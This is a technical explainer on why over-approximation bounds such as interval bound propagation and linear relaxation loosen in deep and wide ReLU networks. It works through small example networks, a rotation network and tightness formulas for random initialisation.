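# Why over-approximation bounds grow loose in deep and wide neural networks

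## What an over-approximation bound is and when it is loose

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network for every input in some set. A typical statement is that an image classifier's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by a tiny amount. Exact proofs take a lot of computation, so many verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every output the network can produce on those inputs and usually others as well. If every output in this set satisfies the statement, so does the network. In deep or wide networks, though, the set is often so large that it includes outputs that violate the statement but that the network never produces. The verifier then can't prove the statement even when it is true.

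Most of this work concerns feed-forward ReLU networks, which compute their output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, the bias. For a whole layer this is z = Wx + b, where x is the vector of the previous layer's values, W is the matrix of weights, and b is the vector of biases. Each neuron then applies the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive value unchanged (the neuron is active) and turns a negative value into 0 (the neuron is inactive). The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, it produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

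The perturbation region is the set of inputs for which the statement must hold, usually every input within ε of a given one in each coordinate. A classifier is robust on this region if, for every wrong class, the logit of that class minus the logit of the right class stays below zero. A verifier must therefore determine whether the largest value this difference can take is below zero.

### Why the exact range is hard to compute

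Once we fix which neurons are active, a ReLU network is a linear function, and linear programming, a fast and standard optimisation method, can find its maximum. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built an early verifier that avoids much of this enumeration, and used it to prove several properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. They also argued that verifying such properties is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

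Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the earlier proof that reachability is NP-hard. The reachability problem is to decide whether some input in a region leads to an output of a specified kind, such as a misclassification. The difficulty lies in choosing the on/off state of every ReLU. Once the correct states are guessed, a linear program solves the rest in polynomial time, and if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time. Without that limit, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

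Proving that *no* such input exists is the complement of this problem, so it is in coNP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that several versions of the robustness question are coNP-complete, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends coNP-hardness to networks with one hidden layer and one output.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests whether hard instances depend on exactly aligned weights by adding small random noise to every weight and bias of a network that encodes a logic puzzle. The answer to the puzzle almost always survives the noise, so no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every noisy network, unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false. The theorem concerns the worst base network and leaves open how hard typical trained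 networks are.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest over-approximation in wide use is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries one lower and one upper bound per neuron through the network, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the bounds of a layer as a box with centre c and radius r. A linear layer turns it into a box with

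centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with all its minus signs removed. The signs drop out of the radius because each input can move in either direction, so a weight of −3 stretches an interval exactly as much as a weight of 3. For ReLU the rule is to apply the function to both ends, so that the interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

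A small network shows the rules at work. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output d, which stands for the logit difference that has to stay negative:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

d = h₂ − h₁ − 1

Let the region be centred at (1, 1) with ε = 1, so both inputs range from 0 to 2. The linear rule puts the centre of (z₁, z₂) at (2, 0) and gives both a radius of 1 + 1 = 2, so the pre-activation bounds are [0, 4] for z₁ and [−2, 2] for z₂. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the second to [0, 2], so h₁ is 2 ± 2 and h₂ is 1 ± 1. The output layer then gives d a centre of 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 and a radius of 1 + 2 = 3, so IBP bounds d between −5 and 1.

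Where x₁ ≥ x₂, both neurons are active and d = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = −2x₂ − 1. Where x₁ < x₂, h₂ is 0 and d = −(x₁ + x₂) − 1. The true range of d across both cases is −5 to −1, so the network is robust on this region, but the IBP bound of 1 does not prove it.

For d to reach 1, h₂ would have to be 2 while h₁ is 0. No input does both, because h₂ equals 2 only at (2, 0) and h₁ equals 0 only at (0, 0). Each hidden interval is exact on its own. The error appears at the output layer, where the bound calculation combines the intervals as if h₁ and h₂ could vary independently. This effect is known as lost dependence.

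Verifiers can avoid one loss of this sort at the output by folding the subtraction of logits into the last linear layer, as Gowal and colleagues do. The example does the same by computing d directly. Bounding the two logits separately and then subtracting their worst-case bounds never gives a tighter result and can give a looser one.

### Linear relaxation and complete verifiers

A linear relaxation keeps some of the information that a box throws away. Between a neuron's pre-activation bounds l and u, the graph of ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line. The relaxation places one straight line above this graph and another below it, and the verifier then assumes only that the neuron's output lies between the two. (If l and u are both positive or both negative, the graph has no bend and the lines coincide with it.) This gives every neuron an upper and a lower bound that are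 linear in the previous layer. Back-substitution, which *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) describes step by step, chains these bounds together. To bound the output from above, the verifier replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line, working back layer by layer until only the inputs remain. It then evaluates the resulting expression at the corner of the input region where it is largest.

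In the example h₁ simply equals x₁ + x₂. The neuron h₂ is unstable, meaning that its pre-activation can have either sign, and the line on top of its graph is z₂/2 + 1. Substitution gives

d ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 − (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = −x₁/2 − 3x₂/2,

and the largest value of the right-hand side on the region is 0. That is better than IBP's 1, because x₁ and x₂ partly cancel before anyone takes a worst case. It just misses all the same, since a proof needs a number below zero.

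Going further back helps because the verifier can evaluate the resulting expression over more exact bounds, although each substitution makes the expression looser. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) presents this as a trade-off. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), DeepPoly, a widely used method of this type, computes a candidate bound at every layer on the way back.

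IBP and linear relaxation are both incomplete methods, because a bound on the wrong side of zero doesn't settle whether the property holds. A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with a proof or a counterexample. It usually does this by splitting an unstable neuron into its active and inactive cases and bounding each case again. One split is enough here, because the network is linear once h₂ is held active or inactive, so back-substitution is exact. The maximum is −1 in both cases.

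Real networks need far more splits, and tighter bounds reduce that number. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025, combines fast linear bounds with this kind of case-splitting. Loose bounds don't make a complete verifier's answers wrong, but they can make it run out of time. Under the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), every instance has a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

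### Bound width, tightness and failed proofs

In this literature, "loose" can refer to three things, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about which networks are hard to verify. The first is bound width, the computed upper bound minus the computed lower bound. The second is tightness, written τ, which is the width of the smallest box containing the true outputs divided by the width of the computed box. A value of 1 means the computed box is exact, and a value near 0 means it is much wider than necessary. The third is failure to prove a true property, which depends on where the bound falls relative to zero. Small changes to the example network show how the three differ.

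| Network | True range of d | IBP range | Width | τ | Does IBP prove d < 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, d = h₂ − h₁ − 1 | −5 to −1 | −5 to 1 | 6 | 0.67 | No, though it is true |
| Output weights and bias × 10 | −50 to −10 | −50 to 10 | 60 | 0.67 | No, though it is true |
| Output bias −3 instead of −1 | −7 to −3 | −7 to −1 | 6 | 0.67 | Yes |
| h₁ removed, d = h₂ − 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 | 1 | No, and it is false |

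Multiplying the output layer by ten changes no classification, because d keeps its sign everywhere. The width grows tenfold, but τ stays at 4/6 because the true range grows by the same factor. Multiplying the hidden layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the output weights by ten leaves the network's function and output bounds unchanged, but makes every hidden interval ten times as wide. Width is a fair way to compare two methods on one network, where the true range is the same for both, but across networks it mostly reflects the scale of the weights.

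*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), by Mao, Müller and colleagues, introduced this ratio for IBP. Mao and colleagues point out that Shi and colleagues had used "tightness" for the width itself in 2021. Calculating τ requires the true range, which is hard to compute, so for ReLU networks Mao and colleagues use a local version. They let ε shrink towards zero, so that no neuron switches and the network is linear, and compare how fast the true box and the IBP box grow with ε. They checked this approximation against exact computation on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. The relative error was at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1. This supports using the approximation for small regions and small networks, the only cases where the exact computation is feasible.

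Jovanović and colleagues measure a method's tightness on a fixed network by plotting the share of inputs it certifies as robust as a function of ε and taking the area under the curve. On an ordinarily trained digit classifier, IBP scores 0.73 and CROWN, a linear relaxation with back-substitution, scores 3.36. The ranking is largely empirical, since there are only a few pairs of methods where one can be proved tighter than the other on every network.

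Mao and colleagues also give an example of a failed proof, on a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two linear layers with a ReLU layer between them. The network is robust if the logit difference y₂ − y₁ stays below zero. The difference has a true maximum of −0.3, but the IBP upper bound is 0.6, so IBP cannot certify the region even though the network is robust on it. The smallest box around the true outputs would have been enough to certify it. Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any continuous classifier, the smallest box around the logit differences determines exactly whether the classifier is robust. The failure therefore comes from boxing the intermediate layers.

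The bound of 0.6 is loose but still correct, because the difference never exceeds 0.6. This property is called soundness. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) defines it as the requirement that the computed set contain every output the network produces on the region. A proof based on a sound bound is valid however loose the bound is, as in the third row of the table.

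A failed proof, however, is not evidence against the network. The original network and the one without h₁ have the same IBP upper bound of 1, but one of them is robust and the other misclassifies the input (2, 0). Mirman and colleagues show a robust one-input network for which IBP returns the output interval −1 to 1 on each of three neighbouring regions, so it cannot determine the sign of the output, and therefore the class, on any of them. They also report that for naturally trained image classifiers, verification succeeds on only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail.

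## Dependence between neurons that the bounds forget

IBP's bounds stay loose when the ReLUs are removed from the example network. Without them, d = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = −2x₂ − 1. With both inputs between 0 and 2, the true range is still −5 to −1. IBP still computes the hidden intervals [0, 4] for z₁ and [−2, 2] for z₂, and it now bounds d between −7 and 1. Without activation functions, no neuron can switch, so the whole error comes from ignoring the dependence between z₁ and z₂.

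### A network that only rotates

Stacking linear layers can multiply this error. Consider a network with two inputs in which every layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees and does nothing else:

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

The perturbation region is a square of radius ε. After one layer the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has radius √2ε. IBP computes exactly this box, so its bounds on each coordinate are still exact. After the second layer the true set is again an upright square of radius ε. But IBP rotates the whole box from the first layer, including the corners that no input reaches, and puts a new box around the result. This multiplies the radius by √2 again, to 2ε.

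Eight layers that each rotate the input by 45° make a full turn, so the network returns every input unchanged. The IBP box, however, grows by a factor of √2 at each layer and ends up (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the input box.

| Layers | True radius | IBP radius | Tightness τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41ε | 1.41ε | 1 |
| 2 | ε | 2ε | 0.5 |
| 4 | ε | 4ε | 0.25 |
| 8 | ε | 16ε | 0.06 |

Splitting the same full turn into more, smaller steps makes the bound looser. A layer that rotates by an angle h, up to 90 degrees, multiplies the IBP radius by cos h + sin h. Sixteen layers of 22.5 degrees give a box about 72 times too wide, and as the steps shrink the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535. All these networks compute the same function as a single layer that copies its inputs, and IBP is exact on that layer. The looseness therefore depends on both the function and how the weights divide it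 into layers.

### The same problem in interval arithmetic

IBP applies interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. Ramon Moore developed interval arithmetic in the 1960s to get guaranteed error bounds from a computer. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) describes two ways the resulting ranges become too wide.

The dependency problem arises when the same variable occurs more than once in an expression. *Why Intervals Break* (Rossetti, 2026) uses the simplest case, x − x, to explain why interval bounds fail in deep networks. The answer is always 0, but if x lies between 1 and 2, interval subtraction gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences as different numbers. Neher and colleagues use x/(1 + x) on the same range. Its true values run from 1/2 to 2/3, but dividing [1, 2] by [2, 3] gives 1/3 to 1. Rewriting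 the expression as 1 − 1/(1 + x) leaves only one x, and interval arithmetic then gives the exact range.

The other is the wrapping effect, which appears when a box encloses a set that isn't box-shaped. According to Neher and colleagues, Moore first observed it in 1965. The classic example, from his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*, is a differential equation whose solutions travel in circles. A program follows a rectangle of starting points through time and encloses it in a new upright box at every step. The true rectangle only rotates, but the boxes grow exponentially, because each box includes points that no solution from the original rectangle reaches, and the next box must enclose the paths from those points too. The same thing happens in the rotation network, with layers in place of time steps.

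Neher and colleagues keep the two effects apart. In a single 45-degree turn each input occurs only once in each output, so there is no dependency problem and both output intervals are exact. The box still has twice the area of the true set. Over several layers, though, the two effects describe the same error. The box around the first layer admits pairs of values that cannot occur together, which is wrapping. Written in terms of the inputs, the first output of the second layer is

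((x₁ + x₂) + (x₂ − x₁))/2 = x₂,

where x₁ occurs twice and cancels. That is the dependency problem. IBP counts both occurrences of x₁ towards the radius.

### What IBP loses in a linear network

For networks made only of linear layers, the loss has an exact formula. Let W₁ to W_L be the weight matrices and let ε be the vector of input radii. Mao and colleagues proved that the smallest box around the true outputs and the IBP box have the same centre, and that their radii are

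true radius = |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

As before, the bars remove the minus signs from a matrix. The true radius is found by multiplying all the matrices together before removing the signs, whereas IBP removes them at every layer. Biases shift both boxes equally and do not change either radius.

A path runs from one input to one output through one neuron in each hidden layer, and its weight is the product of the weights along the way. Suppose the positive path weights from an input to an output sum to P and the negative ones to −N. The input contributes |P − N| times its radius to the output's radius, but IBP computes the contribution as P + N times its radius. The excess is twice the smaller of P and N, because IBP ignores the cancellation between positive and negative paths.

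In the example without ReLUs, x₁ reaches d along two paths, one through z₂ with weight 1 and one through z₁ with weight −1. The weights cancel, so x₁ contributes 0 to the true radius, but it contributes 2 to the IBP radius because IBP adds the absolute values of the weights. Both paths from x₂ have weight −1, so x₂ contributes 2 to each radius. The true radius is therefore 2 and the IBP radius is 4, and all of the difference comes from x₁.

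When every layer uses the same matrix T, the two products become powers of T and powers of |T|. Neher and colleagues give the same expression for the simplest interval methods on linear differential equations. They compare the spectral radii of T and |T|. A matrix's spectral radius is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it determines the long-run growth per step. For the 45-degree rotation, it is 1 for T and √2 for |T|, so the error compounds with every layer even though rotation preserves lengths.

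The formulas also hold for a ReLU network on a region small enough that no neuron switches between active and inactive. Inactive neurons drop out of the products, and the cancellation problem is the same for the active ones.

### When IBP loses nothing

IBP is exact on a linear network when there is nothing to cancel. For two layers, Mao and colleagues state this as a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. For every input j and output i, the path weights

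W₂[i, k] · W₁[k, j]

must all be at least 0, or all be at most 0, as k runs over the hidden neurons. If the condition holds, IBP gives the smallest possible box for every input region. If a single input has both a positive and a negative path to the same output, IBP overestimates that output whenever the input varies.

Non-negative weights satisfy the condition, since every path weight is then a product of non-negative numbers. They aren't necessary, because reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of one hidden neuron leaves every path weight unchanged, so a linear network can contain negative weights and still be exact. But if no weight is zero, every hidden neuron must have either the same pattern of signs as the first one, across both its incoming and outgoing weights, or the opposite pattern. Reversing the signs for the neurons with the opposite pattern makes all the patterns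 identical. One hidden neuron therefore can't respond to the sum of two inputs while another responds to their difference.

The restriction also constrains the function that the network computes. Four paths connect two inputs to two outputs through one hidden neuron. The product of the four path weights contains each of the four individual weights twice, so it is a square and must be positive. Under the sign condition, each entry of the combined matrix W₂W₁ has the same sign as the paths that contribute to it. The four corresponding entries must therefore also have a positive product, so any three of their signs determine the fourth.

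Under this rule, the signs in one row and one column of a d × d matrix determine all the others. Mao and colleagues conclude that only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, provided that W₁, W₂ and W₂W₁ have no zero entries. For d = 100, 199 of the 10,000 signs are free.

The 45-degree rotation breaks the rule because its matrix has three positive entries and one negative entry. No two-layer linear network without zero weights can compute it and have exact IBP bounds. A network with zero weights can do both by copying the inputs in the first layer and rotating them in the second. The count of 2d − 1 therefore applies to dense networks, and sparse ones can be less constrained.

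Adding layers makes the condition stricter because more paths must agree in sign. Random weights almost never satisfy it, and their bounds loosen as width and depth increase. Training can push a network towards satisfying it, but this reduces accuracy.

### Representations that keep the dependence

None of this makes rotations intrinsically hard to bound. A different representation of the set removes the error completely. Affine arithmetic, which Rump and Kashiwagi describe in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, writes each quantity as a centre plus a sum of error terms:

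c + γ₁e₁ + γ₂e₂ + … + γₖeₖ

Each error term e can take any value between −1 and 1, and different quantities can share the same e. If C is a quantity written with these terms, C − C is exactly 0 because every term cancels. The possible values of two quantities that share error terms form a slanted shape called a zonotope, whereas separate intervals would form an upright rectangle.

The input square of the rotation network, centred at zero, is (εe₁, εe₂). One layer turns it into ε(e₁ + e₂)/√2 and ε(e₂ − e₁)/√2. The second layer adds and subtracts these expressions to give (εe₂, −εe₁), in which each coordinate has radius exactly ε. After eight layers the pair is (εe₁, εe₂) again, without the 16-fold error.

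Back-substitution is exact on linear networks for the same reason. It combines the weights of all the layers before taking a worst case over the inputs, so the absolute value applies to the combined weights. In the example without ReLUs, it gives −2x₂ − 1 and the correct upper bound of −1. It has to go all the way to the input, because if it stops at a hidden layer and uses the intervals there, it still treats the values in that layer as independent.

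Keeping track of the dependence between neurons requires more storage. IBP stores one radius per neuron, while an expression in the original inputs needs up to one coefficient per input for every neuron. The method must also represent any new error that arises during the computation. Neher and colleagues discuss a method that stores a slanted box, or parallelepiped, as a matrix and an upright box, without multiplying them out. For a linear differential equation, this eliminates the wrapping of the original set. But each time step adds small discretisation and rounding errors, which the method has to enclose in the same slanted shape. Once the shape becomes very thin, enclosing even a small error means enlarging it a lot, and Neher and colleagues regard eventual breakdown as the usual outcome. Affine arithmetic instead gives each new error its own term, so the expressions get longer.

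Tracking dependence also doesn't guarantee a tighter result when an operation is nonlinear. Rump and Kashiwagi give the example of squaring a quantity between 1 and 3. Basic affine arithmetic bounds the square between −1 and 9, but ordinary interval arithmetic gives the exact range of 1 to 9. They address this by carrying an ordinary interval alongside the affine expression and using both.

Rossetti points out that verifiers that keep linear expressions in the inputs still add error at neurons that can switch between active and inactive, because ReLU is nonlinear. He also describes DPNEURIFYFV, a verifier that replaces some of its accumulated expressions with fresh variables. A few well-chosen replacements can tighten the bounds, but too many discard useful dependence on the inputs.

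### Round input regions

The inputs can also depend on each other. They are independent when each varies freely within its own interval, but some robustness questions instead allow any input vector in an ℓ2 ball, which means any within a straight-line distance ρ of the original. If one pixel changes by the full ρ, the others can't change at all. The smallest box around the ball loses this dependence because it lets every pixel change by ρ at once. With n inputs, the corners of the box lie √n·ρ from the centre, which for a 28 × 28 image is 28 times the permitted distance.

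*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor results of linear relaxation on ℓ2 regions to this box. In a purely linear network, back-substitution loses nothing, because the verifier can find the worst case of the final expression over the ball itself. But with ReLUs, standard methods choose relaxation lines that are valid over the whole box.

Take f = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the ball of radius 1 around zero. Over the box, the standard lower bound is

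f ≥ −x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1.

The bound touches f at the corner (1, 1), which lies outside the ball. Inside the ball, it lies strictly below f, so the constant can rise from −1 to −1/√2 and the bound stays valid. The bound's minimum over the ball then rises from about −1.71 to −1.41, which is the true minimum of f.

SDP-CROWN makes this correction in general. It keeps the slopes of an ordinary linear bound and computes a better constant for the ball, using one extra parameter per layer. For a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that the new constant is the best possible for the given slopes. The old constant is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of certain coefficients, and the new one to the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio between these two can't exceed √n, so the constant can improve by a factor of at most √n. In the example, n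 is 2 and the improvement reaches this limit. For deeper networks or other centres there is no such formula, and Chiu and colleagues rely on experiments.

In their largest test on colour photographs, Chiu and colleagues used a network with about 65,000 neurons and 200 images. α-CROWN, a linear-relaxation verifier that optimises its slopes, certified 2.5% of the images, and SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%. Attacks showed that no sound method could certify more than 72.5%. A much cruder method, which multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a straight-line distance, certified 47.5%. This method never uses a box, so its result supports the explanation that the box causes most of the looseness. But the researchers had retrained all their networks to keep this product small, so the gap may be different on ordinary networks.

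The correction doesn't recover all of the dependence either. On a small digit classifier, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of the images, fewer than the 36% that β-CROWN certified by splitting neurons into cases. A method that models how pairs of neurons vary together certified 53%, just below the 54% that withstood attacks, but it needed far more computation.

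## How fast box bounds loosen with width and depth before training

In the rotation network, the IBP box grew by a factor of √2 at every layer. The bounds loosen much faster in a random network of realistic width. Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, usually independent and equally likely to be negative or positive. Positive and negative paths therefore largely cancel in the true output, but IBP ignores this cancellation. Because the weights are independent, we can also calculate the average loss of tightness for any width and depth.

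### One hidden layer

The calculation relies on positive and negative terms mostly canceling in a random sum. If you toss a coin 100 times, counting +1 for heads and −1 for tails, the total ends up about 8 away from zero on average. If tails also count as +1, nothing cancels and the total is always 100. For 10,000 tosses, the corresponding figures are about 80 and 10,000. The signed total's average distance from zero grows like the square root of the number of tosses, while the unsigned total grows in proportion to the number of tosses.

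Mao and colleagues apply this to a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons. The weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and each layer has its own standard deviation. Each input reaches each output along d paths, one per hidden neuron, and the weight of each path is the product of two random numbers. Apart from a constant factor that is the same for both boxes, these products are X₁Y₁, X₂Y₂, …, X_dY_d, where every X and Y is a standard normal variable. By the product formulas for linear networks, each input adds |X₁Y₁ + … + X_dY_d| to the true radius and |X₁Y₁| + … + |X_dY_d| to the IBP radius.

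The IBP radius is easier to average. A standard normal variable has an average absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.80, so each |XY| averages 2/π. The d terms together give

average IBP contribution = 2d/π.

For the true radius, first hold the Ys fixed. The signed sum is then a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation √(Y₁² + … + Y_d²), so its average absolute value is √(2/π) times this square root. Each squared Y averages 1, which makes the root about √d:

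average true contribution ≈ √(2d/π).

The ratio of the two is τ ≈ √(π/(2d)). For the exact value, √d has to give way to the true average of the square root. That average involves the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, and the result is

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)).

| Hidden width d | Exact τ | √(π/(2d)) | IBP box is too wide by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
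| 2 | 0.785 | 0.886 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.396 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 500 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 18 |

The input radii and the standard deviations of the weights cancel in the ratio, and the numbers of inputs and outputs don't matter, so τ depends only on the hidden width. Making the hidden layer four times as wide halves τ.

In a linear network both radii are proportional to ε, so the largest ε that IBP can certify is τ times the largest ε for which the network is robust. With τ = 0.056, IBP can certify a network that is robust up to ε = 0.1 only up to ε = 0.0056.

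This τ is the average true radius divided by the average IBP radius, with both averages taken over random draws of the weights. Mao and colleagues note that it generally differs from the average of τ over individual networks. With a single input, the true radius is one random sum, which can be near zero or well above its average, so τ varies a lot from one network to the next. With many inputs and a wide hidden layer, both radii are sums of many similar terms and vary little, so the formula is also a good guide to individual networks.

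Mao and colleagues presented these results at the ICLR conference in 2024. In their revised paper, they report formalising all the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This protects against algebra errors, but it can't show that the assumptions fit the networks people use.

Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues had already exploited the same effect in *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (2019). They study a linear layer, a ReLU and another linear layer, again with random normal weights. They replace the ReLU with a fixed switch for each neuron, which is on if the neuron's upper bound is at least zero and off otherwise. This makes the block linear, so they can multiply its matrices together before taking absolute values. They prove that, on average over the weights, their interval can become arbitrarily tighter than IBP's as the number of hidden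 neurons grows.

The interval is unsound because it covers the true range only in expectation, for a large number of inputs and under an extra assumption about how far the true bounds lie from the average output. It can miss outputs of a particular network, so a verifier can't base a proof on it.

### Adding layers

For deeper networks, Mao and colleagues take the layers two at a time. With six layers, the true radius depends on the product of all six matrices, with the minus signs removed at the end. Removing them after every second layer instead can only make the entries larger, because it throws away some of the cancellation:

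|W₆W₅W₄W₃W₂W₁| ≤ |W₆W₅| · |W₄W₃| · |W₂W₁|.

Each pair on the right is a two-layer network, so on average |W₂W₁| is τ(d) times |W₂||W₁|, where d is the width of the layer between W₁ and W₂. The pairs are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, and the three factors of τ multiply.

A network with L layers contains ⌊L/2⌋ pairs, where the brackets mean rounding down. If L is odd, the spare layer adds the same factor to both sides and changes nothing. Since τ(d) is largest for the narrowest hidden layer, whose width is d_min, the result is

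τ ≤ τ(d_min)^⌊L/2⌋.

For six layers with 500 neurons in each hidden layer, this gives 0.056³, or less than 0.0002, so the average IBP box is at least 5,600 times as wide as the average true box.

The actual loss is even larger, because the inequality keeps the cancellation within each pair but drops the cancellation between pairs. With normally distributed weights, the exact value isn't much harder to find. A random layer with d neurons stretches any fixed vector by the same kind of square root as before, √(Y₁² + … + Y_d²), times the standard deviation of its weights. Applying this layer by layer shows that every hidden layer contributes its own factor:

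τ = τ(d₁) · τ(d₂) ⋯ τ(d_{L−1}).

A six-layer network has five hidden layers, so at width 500 the exact value is 0.056⁵, or about 0.00000055, which makes the IBP box about 1.8 million times too wide.

Adding depth therefore loosens the bounds far more than adding width. In a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, doubling the width of that layer multiplies τ by 0.71, while adding a second hidden layer of 500 neurons multiplies it by 0.056. The single hidden layer would have to grow to about 160,000 neurons to reduce τ as much as the second layer does.

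### Adding ReLUs

ReLUs make box bounds slightly tighter in random networks. Mao and colleagues derive this for two layers with a ReLU between them, on a region so small that no neuron switches between active and inactive. At a given input, each hidden neuron is active with probability one half, and an inactive neuron contributes no paths. Whether a neuron is active is independent of the size of its weights, because reversing the signs of all its incoming weights makes an active neuron inactive without changing their sizes.

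The network therefore behaves like a linear one with about d/2 hidden neurons. Replacing d with d/2 multiplies the linear value by √2, giving √(π/d). At width 500, τ rises from 0.056 to about 0.079.

The factor √2, or about 1.414, is the limit for large widths. Mao and colleagues also estimated it by simulation on images of handwritten digits and got 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. The convolutional estimate is close to the theoretical value even though such a network reuses the same weights at many positions in the image, which breaks the assumption of independence.

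The √2 result covers only two layers, and the evidence for deeper ReLU networks is empirical. Mao and colleagues varied the width and depth of CNN7, a standard seven-layer convolutional test network in certified training, and measured τ before any training, using small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Both with and without ReLUs, τ fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as the linear theory predicts.

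### How wide the IBP bounds become

The tightness τ compares the IBP box with the true one. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, studied the width of the IBP box on its own. They did so because certified training minimises a loss computed from these bounds, and training can easily diverge or get stuck when the bounds start out enormous. Earlier methods avoided this with a long warm-up, in which ε starts at zero and rises slowly. One of them used 900 of its 2,000 passes through the training data for the warm-up.

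Under the IBP rule, a linear layer multiplies the average interval width by n · E|W|, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and E|W| is the average absolute value of a weight.

ReLU then halves the average width. Take a neuron with pre-activation bounds of −1 and 3. The weights are symmetric around zero, so the mirror image, −3 to 1, is equally likely. ReLU turns the first interval into 0 to 3 and the second into 0 to 1. Both were 4 wide before, and their average width is now 2. The same happens with every mirrored pair, including pairs in which neither interval contains zero, since one of them passes through unchanged and the other shrinks to a point. From one layer's pre-activation bounds to the next, the average width therefore changes by a factor that Shi and colleagues call the difference gain:

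gain = (n/2) · E|W|.

The usual weight initialisation methods make E|W| proportional to 1/√n, so the gain grows like √n. For example, in the uniform version of Xavier initialisation that Shi and colleagues list, E|W| is 1/(2√n) and the gain is √n/4.

In a convolutional layer, n is the number of inputs to a single neuron only. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has n = 576 and a gain of 6. In the seven-layer network, the fully connected layer after the convolutions takes the whole image representation as input, so n is 32,768 and the gain is 45.25. The product of the gains of the second to sixth layers is roughly 117,000.

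Shi and colleagues choose the weights so that the gain is exactly 1. For normally distributed weights with standard deviation σ, E|W| is √(2/π) · σ. Setting (n/2) · √(2/π) · σ equal to 1 and solving for σ gives

σ = √(2π)/n.

This is called IBP initialisation. At n = 32,768, it sets σ to about 0.000076. Kaiming initialisation, another standard method, uses √(2/n) with a normal distribution, or about 0.0078, which is roughly 100 times as large. In tests on layers of four sizes, with 100 random trials per size, IBP initialisation had an average gain between 1.00 and 1.01.

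Residual networks add a layer's input back to its output, so the two interval widths add, doubling the total even when the gain is 1. To offset this, Shi and colleagues also propose dividing the weights after each such connection by 2.

### Stable width, falling tightness

IBP initialisation stops the bounds from exploding, but it doesn't make the IBP box any tighter relative to the true one. It amounts to dividing each layer's normal Kaiming weights by a constant c, which shrinks both boxes by the same factor and leaves τ unchanged. With ReLUs, this holds for every layer if the biases are zero, because max(0, z/c) = max(0, z)/c.

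For the IBP width to stay constant, the true range has to shrink, and the analysis by Shi and colleagues gives the rate. In a random ReLU network, each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by (n/2) · Var(W), where Var(W) is the variance of the weights. Kaiming initialisation sets this factor to 1, so the signal keeps its size from layer to layer. IBP initialisation sets Var(W) = 2π/n², which makes the factor π/n. The typical size of the signal is therefore multiplied by √(π/n) at each layer, and the effect of a small change in the input shrinks at the same rate.

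For a layer with n = 576, the methods compare as follows.

| Initialisation | Change in IBP width per layer | Change in true signal per layer | Signal change divided by width change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | × 6.00 | × 0.41 | 0.068 |
| Xavier, normal | × 9.57 | × 0.71 | 0.074 |
| Kaiming, normal | × 13.54 | × 1 | 0.074 |
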